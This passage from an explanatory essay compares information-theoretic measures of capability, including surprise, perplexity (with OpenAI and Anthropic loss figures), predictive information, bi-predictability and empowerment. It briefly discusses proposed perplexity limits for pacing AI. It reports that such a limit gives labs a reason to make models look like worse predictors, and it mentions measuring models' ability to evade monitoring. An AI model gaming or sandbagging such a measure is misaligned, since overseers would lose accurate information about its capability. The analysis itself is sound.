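| Lever room, all four levers in a fixed order | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever room, levers at random | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Clock room | 2 bits | 0 bits |
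| Noise room | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Both scores are the same for a lever held in one position as for the dark room, even though the agent with the levers could choose any of three other states on its next step. If that agent used its levers for four different jobs, as customers happened to ask for them, its surprise would rise to 2 bits, the same as for the agent in the noise room, which controls nothing.

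## The view that capability is accurate prediction

An agent can have low surprise because it forecasts well or because it has found a place where little happens. If every agent has to forecast the same events, finding such a place no longer helps, and the agent with the lowest average surprise has the best model. Some philosophers and computer scientists think intelligence is mostly a matter of having good predictive models. By "intelligence" they mean something close to capability, so if they are right, a good test of forecasting would also measure capability.

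### Why forecasting might be the core of intelligence

One reason for this view is that acting takes time. A tennis serve at 50 metres per second travels 10 metres in the fifth of a second that a player needs to react, so she has to run to where the ball will be. The same goes for a lion chasing a zebra, and for anything else whose surroundings change faster than its body can respond.

*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, which an organism achieves by reducing its uncertainty about a changing environment. The paper draws on the same family of theories as the free-energy principle, but treats accuracy as the key to a prediction's success.

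An accurate forecast has to be specific as well as right. Suppose a bus will come within the next eight minutes. Someone who gives each minute a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits when it comes. Someone who puts 1/2 on the correct minute has a surprise of 1 bit. Someone who is confident about the wrong minute and leaves 1/64 for the correct one has a surprise of 6 bits.

Poth and colleagues also want predictions to carry over from one setting to another. A driver in an unfamiliar car knows that the middle pedal will slow it down, but has to brake a few times to learn how sharply. Poth and colleagues call this step re-concretisation, fitting something general to a particular situation through direct experience. They think animals are good at it and that language models tend to generalise at the expense of detail. But they say "prediction is not everything", because an animal also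 needs a body that keeps its predictions in line with the world.

Intelligence tests provide another argument. Many of them ask for the next item in a series, such as 3, 6, 12, 24, and people who do well on such questions tend to do well on other mental tests too. But the series 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the steps grow by one each time. Both rules fit, so the test partly measures whether people prefer the same rules as the person who wrote it.

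*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) removes the numbers and words from this kind of test. Each input is a row of ten bits. The system predicts the next row, receives the actual row and adjusts itself. There are 1,024 possible rows, so a blind guess is rarely right. The system has learned a sequence when it can reproduce all of it using its own predictions as inputs. Because the rows are random, knowledge from elsewhere is of little use.

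A lookup table could pass such a test by memorising what came next. Šprogar therefore proposes twelve requirements that a system must meet together, arguing that specialised programs can meet each one separately. One requirement is that every copy of the system starts in the same state, with no knowledge of its environment. This is debatable, since a newborn foal can walk within hours and seems to start with much knowledge of legs and ground.

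No one has yet reported a system that passes all twelve tests without its designers having known what the tests were. A pass wouldn't prove much, because Šprogar offers the requirements as necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, and writes that "prediction alone does not constitute intelligence". His framework therefore supports only a weaker claim, that an agent might need to forecast well to be capable but also need other things.

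### A weather model and three umbrellas

A weather model can forecast rain very well, but it can't act on the forecast. If accurate forecasting were intelligence, the model would be more intelligent about the weather than any sailor, even though it can't close a window when rain is coming. A defender could answer that the model knows about only one subject. But a model that also predicted wheat prices, train times and election results still couldn't act on any of its forecasts.

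The same gap can appear between people who forecast equally well. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and that carrying an umbrella counts as 1 point of bother and getting soaked as 4. Nadia, Tom and Ruth all know for certain each morning whether it will rain. Nadia takes her umbrella only when it will rain, so she averages 0.5 points a day. Ruth takes hers every day and averages 1 point. Tom never takes one and averages 2. All three have an average surprise of 0 bits, so a measure of forecasting gives them the same score.

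Widening what agents have to predict doesn't help. Tom can also foresee exactly what would happen if he took an umbrella, and he still leaves it at home. Theorists have proved that agents competent at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a predictive model of their surroundings, but this shows only that prediction is necessary for competence, not that it is sufficient.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, tries to close this gap. He compares six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning and prediction. He judges them by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for turning an everyday word into a scientific one. A definition should be fairly close to ordinary use, be exact, lead to further discoveries and be simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone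 takes to run 100 metres, for example, would be exact and simple but far from ordinary use.

Chen finds that prediction explains a lot and is practical to measure, but doesn't adequately explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefits. In his own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, he defines intelligence as both the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from those predictions. He calls the second ability gainability. On this definition, Nadia is more intelligent than Tom.

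This gives up the original claim, because two agents with identical forecasts can now have different scores. It still differs from the claim that intelligence is success, because only benefits that come from predictions count. If the forecasts became worthless, Nadia could do no better than carry her umbrella every day and lose 1 point each time, so good forecasts save her half a point a day, while they save Ruth nothing. Ruth stays drier than Tom out of habit, and a tortoise stays comfortable in the rain without forecasts or an umbrella, but neither benefit comes from prediction.

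Benefit is harder to define than accuracy. If Tom enjoys walking in the rain, he is right to leave his umbrella at home, and he is using his forecasts as well as Nadia is. An observer has to know what Tom wants to work out how much he gains. Prediction was attractive as a measure because it seemed to avoid questions about what an agent wants, but measuring gainability requires answering them.

Carnap's own work suggests another solution, which is to score accuracy and gainability separately. Chen recounts that scholars of Carnap's time were arguing over the correct definition of probability. Carnap concluded that they were using one word for two things, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and he thought no broader concept could cover both. Accuracy and gainability may be similarly distinct. If so, a weather model would score very high on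 accuracy and zero on gainability, which is more informative than one number in between.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the most prominent current use of prediction as a measure of capability. It measures how badly a language model predicts text. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind chatbots, that gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model to predict a huge amount of text.

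Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take some text, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. With $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to predict,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{the text before } x_i), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

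Researchers call $L$ the log-perplexity or the loss. It is the model's average surprise per token, in units of natural logarithms instead of bits.

Suppose the text is "She put the kettle on" and the model is given "She". It assigns "put" a probability of 1/16, "the" 1/2, "kettle" 1/64 and "on" 1/2. The surprises are 4, 1, 6 and 1 bits, which average 3 bits, or 2.08 in natural logarithms. The perplexity is therefore 2³ = 8, the same as if each token had been one of eight equally likely options.

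On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for perplexity as a shared measure and published his company's own figures. He says that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also calls the predictor a compressor, because the two are equivalent. A code can store a token to which the model gave probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts better produces smaller files. For example, the four tokens after "She" take 12 bits.

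Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has run the test on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40%. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a probability of 47%). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%).

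These changes in a single number are small compared with the changes in what the models can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Still, Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

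### How well loss tracks capability

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

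If capability is accurate prediction, then capability also started growing about seven times as fast. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the acceleration reflects the company's earlier problems as much as any increase in the pace of discovery, and it may not last.

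Capability indices, which combine results from many tests, don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model can often solve a hard problem by writing out its reasoning, but OpenAI found that this doesn't lower perplexity. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure this ability, which matters a great deal in practice.

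The choice of tokens can also change the perplexity. If a different system treated "the kettle" as one token, the model could assign the same overall probability to the sentence, but the 12 bits would be spread over three tokens instead of four. The average would be 4 bits instead of 3, and the perplexity would be 16 instead of 8. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

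Differences in training data are a further difficulty. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on various combinations of designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they decided they couldn't compare the models by their loss on one fixed dataset and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. OpenAI's models also differed in their training data, and one trained on more code would probably predict OpenAI's code better, even if it was no better at anything else.

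The clearest evidence that loss and capability can diverge comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to Pachocki published on 4 December, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But labs then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Loss doesn't reflect this stage because it is measured on the model before reinforcement learning.

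oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists figures that Kaplan used to make the point. The index is Anthropic's own measure of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four but ranks third. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Like Nadia and Tom, these models make much the same forecasts but get different results. Reinforcement learning seems to account for much of what Chen calls gainability.

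Other figures also support Anthropic's argument, so it doesn't rest only on an index that Anthropic made. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used a different index to study models whose weights anyone can download. He estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, their capability rises 52% as fast as that of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress doesn't show up in perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether this also applies to the leading companies' models.

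Part of the reason is that loss weights every token equally. In a program of 1,000 tokens, a single token may decide whether the program works. If a model's probability for that token falls from 1/2 to 1/1,000, the model goes from writing it correctly half the time to almost never, but its average loss over the program rises by only 0.006.

### Perplexity as a limit

Pachocki wants to use perplexity to set limits as well as to make comparisons. He proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

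A limit on perplexity gives a lab that wants to keep going a reason to make its models look like worse predictors than they are, whereas the usual worry is that an agent will cheat to improve its score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say that it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would score badly on ordinary text. Suppose its loss is 0.70 on most tokens, but one token in a hundred contains a Z and gets a probability of about one in 500 million, for a loss of 20. Its average loss is then 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.89. That is only slightly better than GPT-4's average, though the model predicts 99% of the text far better than GPT-4 does.

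Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though not as good as other proposals for slowing AI development. They list four problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Labs' figures are hard to compare, perplexity is far removed from tests that people could act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Kaplan also thinks labs could shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. His more serious objection is that labs under a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The measure would then become less reliable because people were acting on it. The figures for GPT-4o and o1 show how much capability labs could add without changing the loss, and a limit would give them a stronger reason to do so. Kaplan would combine several measures, including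 overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Comparing companies would also be difficult because each tests its models on its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that the two companies' curves can be compared by shape but not by height. A shared set of test text would fix that, but it would have to stay secret so that labs couldn't train on it.

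### Predicting text that the model cannot change

The text in OpenAI's test is fixed, so a model can't make it simpler, skip to an easier passage or end the test early. This is a great advantage over the Tetris and Doom experiments, where surprise-minimising agents can influence what they have to predict.

Fixed text also removes some of the ambiguity in average surprise. If two models read the same tokens, the text's unpredictability is the same for both, so any difference in loss must come from their errors. The size of that unpredictability, the floor that Pachocki mentions, is still unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, then reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 59% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.20, it removed only 29%.

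The drawback is that the test leaves out action entirely. As in the clock room, the next state comes whatever the model does, so the test measures only how well the model has learned the sequence. That is useful to know about a model that will go on to write programs or run experiments, but it can't show how good the model's choices will be.

Once a model starts writing, it can make the text predictable, because each token it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. A model that answered every question by repeating the word "yes" endlessly would soon have a perplexity on its own output close to 1, the best possible score.

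## The view that capability is information shared between past and future

A language model that repeats "yes" forever predicts its own output almost perfectly, but only because there is hardly anything to predict. Some researchers therefore prefer a score that is high only when the future is both varied and predictable. A melody meets both conditions because its notes keep changing but a listener can often tell what comes next. The score would be low for a single held note, which has no variety, and for random notes, which nobody can predict.

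Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information, which was 1 bit for the alternating lamp and 0 for the steady and random ones, as

$$I_{\text{pred}} = H(\text{future}) - H(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

They argue that, since acting takes time, only the predictive part of what an animal senses can be useful to it.

In the clock room, the next state has 2 bits of entropy and knowing the current state removes all of it, so the predictive information is 2 bits. Looking further ahead doesn't increase it, because the current state also determines every later one. In the noise room, knowing the past removes no uncertainty about any future state, so the predictive information is 0. In the lever room, the predictive information depends on what the agent does.

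| Room and behaviour | $H(S')$ | $H(S' \mid S)$ | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Noise room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Clock room | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Lever room, same lever every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever room, levers at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever room, all four levers in a fixed order | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

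This measure improves on low surprise because an agent gains nothing by holding one lever or hiding in the dark. But the agent in the clock room gets the maximum score for something it had no part in, and the agent that pulls levers at random gets 0 even though it decides every state. This is not a problem for Bialek and colleagues, who offer predictive information as a measure of a process's complexity and describe it as a property of the data. Anyone who uses it to measure capability has to show separately that the agent produced the complexity.

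A repeating cycle of four states has at most 2 bits of predictive information, and a cycle of 1,024 states has at most 10. Predictive information keeps growing only if there is something left to learn. If someone tosses a coin with an unknown bias, each toss gives a little information about the bias, and so about later tosses. Bialek and colleagues show that for $K$ unknown quantities of this kind, predictive information grows as $\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$ after $N$ observations. Going from a thousand tosses to a million adds about 5 bits of predictive information, while the tosses supply up to a million bits in total. Most of the information an observer takes in therefore doesn't help predict the future.

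### Robots that maximise it

A robot that maximised the predictive information of its own sensors should move in many different ways without moving at random. *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (Martius, Der and Ay, 2013) describes earlier experiments, including work by Ay and others in 2008, on a chain of physically joined wheeled robots in which a separate artificial neuron controlled each wheel. The predictive information from a single wheel's sensor was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to get around. Effective behaviour in a complicated machine could therefore be identified from one stream of sensor readings.

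Martius and colleagues extended the method to more complicated bodies and to behaviour that keeps changing. Their robots learn a simple model that predicts the next sensor readings, and the score covers a short window of time:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|D|$$

$|\Sigma|$ measures how widely the readings spread around the model's forecast by the end of the window, and $|D|$ measures the spread of the noise added at each step. The score is high when the robot's dynamics amplify small disturbances into larger movements.

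Martius and colleagues left the second term out of the rule that adjusts the controller because they assumed that the controller's settings don't affect the noise. The rule therefore only increases variety. The robots' movements stayed fairly predictable because simple controllers tend to produce regular behaviour, not because the rule rewarded it. The experiments are good evidence about what happens when a rule increases variety in a robot that already tends to move regularly, but weaker evidence about the full objective.

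For example, suppose a single neuron can hold a joint in either of two positions. The rule makes the current position less and less stable until the joint flips to the other one, then does the same there, so the joint rocks back and forth even though nobody programmed a rhythm.

One of the simulated robots, the Armband, is a flexible loop with 18 motorised joints, each controlled by its own neuron. Its motors are too weak to hold it in the shape of a wheel. With fixed controller settings, Martius and colleagues could not get it to travel far. When the rule changed the settings quickly enough, the joints began to work together and the loop rolled along. It climbed over some obstacles and reversed at walls, and it stopped when they switched the rule off.

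They also put a humanoid with 17 joints in four settings: on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. Each run lasted 40 minutes and began with the same controller settings. The controller settings became similar across runs in the same environment but differed between environments. A small number of variables could describe the humanoid's movements over a few seconds, but describing longer stretches took more variables because it kept switching from one coordinated pattern to another.

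Martius and colleagues avoid calling this learning, since "actually nothing is learnt" and the robot never settles on a final behaviour. They suggest that a second level of learning could build skills from the patterns. A humanoid that can move in many coordinated ways could become capable, but it was not tested on producing a particular movement on demand.

### Combining it with a task

In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) tested whether predictive information makes robots better at specific tasks. They added the one-step version, $H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t)$, to the reward for three simulated tasks, and called its two parts diversity and compliance. They also ran each task with diversity alone, which shows whether compliance, the predictability part, contributes anything.

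The first task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. Keeping it balanced conflicts with the bonus, because a balanced pole hardly varies. Predictive information sped up early learning, but the improvement was not significant and depended on choosing the right weight. Diversity alone did better, improving both the speed of learning and the final performance at every weight tested.

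The second task was walking, with a six-legged robot whose controller was already known to suit the job. Neither bonus had a noticeable effect.

In the third task, a six-legged robot had to climb out of a walled arena and received no task reward until it was outside. The bonus helped a great deal at first. The table shows approximately how many learning updates the robot needed before it escaped reliably, with the bonus set at 1% of the scale of the task reward.

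| Height of walls | Updates without the bonus | Updates with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No walls | 500 | 250 |
| 0.1 metres | 1,100 | 350 |
| 0.2 metres | 5,000 | 1,000 |

A robot that gets no reward until it escapes can't tell a nearly successful movement from a useless one, so any reason to try varied movements helps. Once the robot could escape, however, the bonus became a distraction. In the long run, robots with the bonus did no better than those without it, and some did worse.

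Zahedi and colleagues found that predictive information was equal to or worse than diversity alone in all their tests, and they advise against adding it to a reward in this way. This counts against the view that capability needs both variety and predictability, since adding predictability never helped. But the test was crude. The pole and cart were already so regular that there was no more predictability to find, and for the six-legged robots, Zahedi and colleagues calculated the score from randomly chosen pairs of sensors because using the whole body would have taken too long. They suggest reducing the weight on the bonus as learning goes on, which would keep the fast start and might avoid the later disadvantage.

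Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, include the agent's action in what counts as the past. Their agent chooses its policy to maximise

$$I(S,A;S') + \alpha V - \lambda I(A;S)$$

The first term is how much information the current state and action together provide about the next state. $V$ is the expected reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to it. For a robot that takes in energy, Still and Precup suggest setting $\alpha$ according to how low its battery is. The last term penalizes complicated policies, in which the action depends closely on the state, by $\lambda$ per bit.

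For random lever-pulling, including the action raises the first term from 0 to 2 bits. The current state alone provides no information about the next one, but the state and action together determine it.

The best policy for this objective favours actions with a high expected reward and actions whose results differ from what usually happens. Still and Precup show this with a two-state world. In the reliable state, the agent can stay or leave, and either choice always works. In the unreliable state, both states are equally likely to come next, whatever the agent does. An agent that maximised only certainty would stay in the reliable state forever, but its states would then have no variety, so the first term would be 0.

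When reward is given no weight, the best policy is to stay with probability 3/4. The agent then spends a third of its time in the unreliable state. The entropy of its next state is 0.918 bits, of which the coin tosses account for 0.333, leaving 0.585 bits. If it left half the time, it would spend half its time in the unreliable state and get only 0.5 bits. The objective therefore makes the agent explore but limits how much randomness it accepts.

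### Bi-predictability

Hafez and colleagues start from the same quantity, $I(S,A;S')$, and divide it by the total entropy of the three variables:

$$P = \frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

$P$, called bi-predictability, is described as the share of the loop's information that ties state, action and result together. Using a ratio is meant to put very different systems on one scale. A robot with 100 sensors will usually have more bits of information, both shared and total, than a robot with two, but not necessarily a higher ratio.

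The ratio $P$ can't exceed one half. The information that the state and action share with the result is at most $H(S')$, the entropy of the result, and at most $H(S)+H(A)$, the most that the state and action can contain together. These two limits add up to the denominator, so the smaller one is at most half of it. If all three entropies are 2 bits, for example, the shared information is at most 2 bits and $P$ is at most 2/6. Hafez and colleagues show that a corresponding ratio for quantum systems can reach 1.

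They also split the lost predictability into forward uncertainty, $H_f = H(S' \mid S,A)$, and backward uncertainty, $H_b = H(S,A \mid S')$. Backward uncertainty is how uncertain the state and action remain for someone who sees only the result. For instance, a guest who finds the kitchen light on can't tell which of two switches someone used.

With uniformly random actions, the four rooms give these values:

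| Room | $H_f$ | $H_b$ | $P$ | Effect, $I(A;S' \mid S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Noise | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Clock | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1/3 | 0 bits |
| Lever | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1/3 | 2 bits |

The ratio is the same for the clock room, where the agent controls nothing, as for the lever room, where it controls everything. The reason is that the numerator is a sum:

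$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S' \mid S)$$

The first part is how predictable the world is without knowing the action, and the second is how much knowing the action adds to that. The clock room has 2 bits in the first part and 0 in the second, and the lever room has the reverse. The second part, which is the "effect" that Hafez and colleagues require of an agent, distinguishes the two rooms, but the ratio alone does not.

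Even the effect condition can fail to detect control. If the agent in the lever room works through the levers in a fixed order, the current state determines the next action, so the action adds no information and the measured effect is 0. To find out whether the levers matter, someone has to interrupt the routine and pull a different lever. The agent also fails another of their conditions, "choice", which requires some uncertainty about the action once the state is known. A chess program that always played the best move would fail this condition too, but would pass if it sometimes moved at random.

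The third condition for agency is that forward and backward uncertainty differ. Hafez and colleagues use the difference, $\Delta H = H_f - H_b$, to judge whether predictability is being lost in the environment or on the agent's side. But the definitions of the two uncertainties imply that

$$\Delta H = H(S') - H(S,A)$$

In a settled loop, $S$ and $S'$ have the same entropy, so the right-hand side becomes $-H(A \mid S)$. The difference then depends only on how random the agent's actions are, which is why it is −2 bits in all four rooms, including the noise room. Extra noise in the environment raises forward and backward uncertainty equally, so the difference can't be used to locate the fault. The third condition also repeats the choice condition in a settled loop.

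### What the measurements show

Hafez and colleagues first measured $P$ in 600 simulations of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in how it starts grow into large ones. The system has no agent and no actions, so $P$ should be close to one half if each state determines the next. $P$ averaged between 0.47 and 0.48, and more chaotic motion did not lower it. $\Delta H$ was almost exactly 0, as the formula above implies for any steady process without actions, whether predictable or not.

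The high value of $P$ is partly due to the short horizon of a thousandth of a second, and a forecast ten seconds ahead would be a much harder test. The simulation recorded the pendulum 1,000 times a second and sorted the readings into bins. The averages for the first 300 simulations imply a state entropy of about 3.6 bits, the same as for 12 equally likely bins. At that level of detail, the pendulum will usually still be in the same bin at the next reading, and chaos has had too little time to affect the forecast.

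Hafez and colleagues then tested trained agents on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. $P$ averaged 0.33 and $\Delta H$ was −0.56 bits. They interpret the drop in $P$ from 0.48 as a consequence of being able to act, since actions add entropy to the formula's denominator. Actions do have that effect, but $P$ is also 0.33 in the clock room with an agent whose actions do nothing, so the HalfCheetah score is compatible with skilled control but is not evidence of it.

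The most useful result is that a monitor tracking $P$, $\Delta H$ and the two uncertainties detected faults more often and sooner than one tracking the reward. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the runners in eight ways, such as by changing gravity or adding noise to their sensors, for a total of 168 trials. The first monitor detected 89% of the disturbances, with a typical delay of 42 time windows. The reward monitor detected 44%, with a typical delay of 184 windows.

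The comparison somewhat favours the first monitor, which raised an alarm if any of its four signals looked abnormal and so had more chances both to catch a fault and to raise a false alarm. Hafez and colleagues also calculated the detection rates without agents whose readings were unstable before the disturbance. But $P$ alone had a typical delay of 74 windows, so the speed advantage doesn't depend entirely on combining signals. It makes sense that a runner's movements would change before its total reward does.

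The monitor treats both a rise and a fall in $P$ as warnings. This suits fault detection, which checks whether an agent is behaving as it normally does, but in a capability score one direction must be better.

Tests on language models support the same conclusion. A small model held long conversations with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and Hafez and colleagues calculated $P$ from how often each token appeared. $P$ detected every contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark that they inserted. It was significantly correlated with a measure of how similar successive messages were in 29 of 34 conditions, but with another model's judgement of their quality in only 15. A conversation can be very coherent even when the participants are agreeing with each other's mistakes.

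Hafez and colleagues conclude that current AI systems have agency but lack intelligence. Their definition of intelligence also requires a system to learn, monitor its own $P$, and change what it observes or does when $P$ goes wrong. They propose a separate program to do the monitoring but have not yet tested the part that would make the corrections. Self-monitoring is a plausible requirement for a reliable agent, but it is less clear why the monitoring should have to use $P$. An agent in the clock room could not learn from $P$ that its actions are useless.

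They also say that earlier measures capture influence in only one direction. That is true of empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define as the capacity of the channel through which an agent acts. But *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) had already paired empowerment with a measure of how much an agent's observations can influence the agent. Measuring the two directions separately avoids the problem of the clock and lever rooms, where a single ratio hides which part of the loop is responsible for its value.

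### Adding prediction and control together

An informal proposal from an online discussion of how to define intelligence gives prediction and control a term each, then subtracts two costs. If $M$ is the agent's internal state, $O'$ its next observation, $A$ its action and $E'$ the next state of the world outside, the proposal is

$$\text{capability} = I(M;O') + I(A;E') - \beta H(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(O' \mid M)\right]$$

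The first term is the number of bits the agent can predict, and the second is the number it can control. The third is the size of its memory multiplied by a weight, $\beta$, which represents things like the energy needed to maintain that memory. The last is the agent's average surprise, where $q$ is the probability it assigned to what it observed.

This has some advantages over a ratio. It charges for memory, so an agent gains nothing by storing a huge record that it never uses, and it shows prediction and control separately before adding them. However, it counts the same uncertainty twice. If the agent's probabilities are correct, its average surprise is $H(O' \mid M)$, which the first term has already subtracted. Together, the first and last terms come to

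$$H(O') - 2H(O' \mid M)$$

Suppose an agent has 2 bits of uncertainty about its next observation, and its memory removes 1 of them. It gains 1 bit for the uncertainty removed and loses 1 bit for the uncertainty that remains, so it scores 0 before any penalty for memory. An agent in the dark room that has learned nothing gets the same score. An agent in the noise room scores −2 bits and could raise its score by moving to the dark room, though the move would not make it more capable.

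The surprise term is only partly redundant, because an agent with mistaken probabilities has a higher average surprise than $H(O' \mid M)$, and it seems right to penalise the excess. Subtracting only this excess would remove the double counting. The first and last terms would then reduce to $H(O')$ minus the agent's average surprise, which is how much better the agent forecasts than someone who knows only how often each observation occurs. The agent in the noise room would score 0, and the agent that removed 1 bit of uncertainty would score 1.

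The problem with the control term is that mutual information doesn't show what causes what, as with the woman whose umbrella matched the weather. An agent in the clock room could remember the time and press a different useless button for each hour. Its memory would perfectly predict the next state, earning 2 bits, and so would its choice of button, earning another 2. With a 2-bit memory, it would score $4 - 2\beta$. An agent in the lever room that decided on a lever, remembered its decision and then pulled it would get the same score.

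The two agents would score differently if the control term were the channel capacity from action to outcome, with the current state held fixed. The buttons in the clock room have a capacity of 0, so the score of the agent there would fall to $2 - 2\beta$, while the score of the agent with the levers would stay at $4 - 2\beta$.

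## The view that capability is control over which state follows

Empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations, distinguishes the lever room from the clock room. Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 that any kind of agent could use it to judge which situations to prefer.

Designers usually steer an adaptive system with a score written for one task, then have to write another for the next. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on a particular task. They noticed that many things animals and people strive for give them more options. A high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and Othello players do well to keep many legal moves available. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people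 would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. People can decide this without imagining every future occasion for using it.

To define empowerment over $n$ steps, suppose that an agent in state $s$ picks $n$ actions in advance, carries them out without looking, and then makes an observation, $O_n$. Its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,O_n \mid s)$$

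The maximum is over every way of choosing the sequence, including choosing it at random. The formula uses the observation, not the state of the world, so changes the agent can't detect don't count.

Klyubin and colleagues show this with an agent and a box on an open grid. On an empty grid, the agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. If there is a box nearby that it can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can't sense the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits wherever the box is. A box that won't move lowers empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it blocks some of the agent's moves.

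### Variety and predictability in one number

With a single action and a state that the agent sees fully, the quantity to maximise is the mutual information between the action and the next state:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

$H(S' \mid A)$ is low when the agent can predict the result of each action, and $H(S')$ is high when its actions can lead to many different results. An agent therefore can't raise its empowerment by finding a place where little happens, since that lowers $H(S')$, or by finding a place where everything changes at random, since that raises $H(S' \mid A)$ along with $H(S')$. Predictive information has the same form as empowerment, with the past in place of the action.

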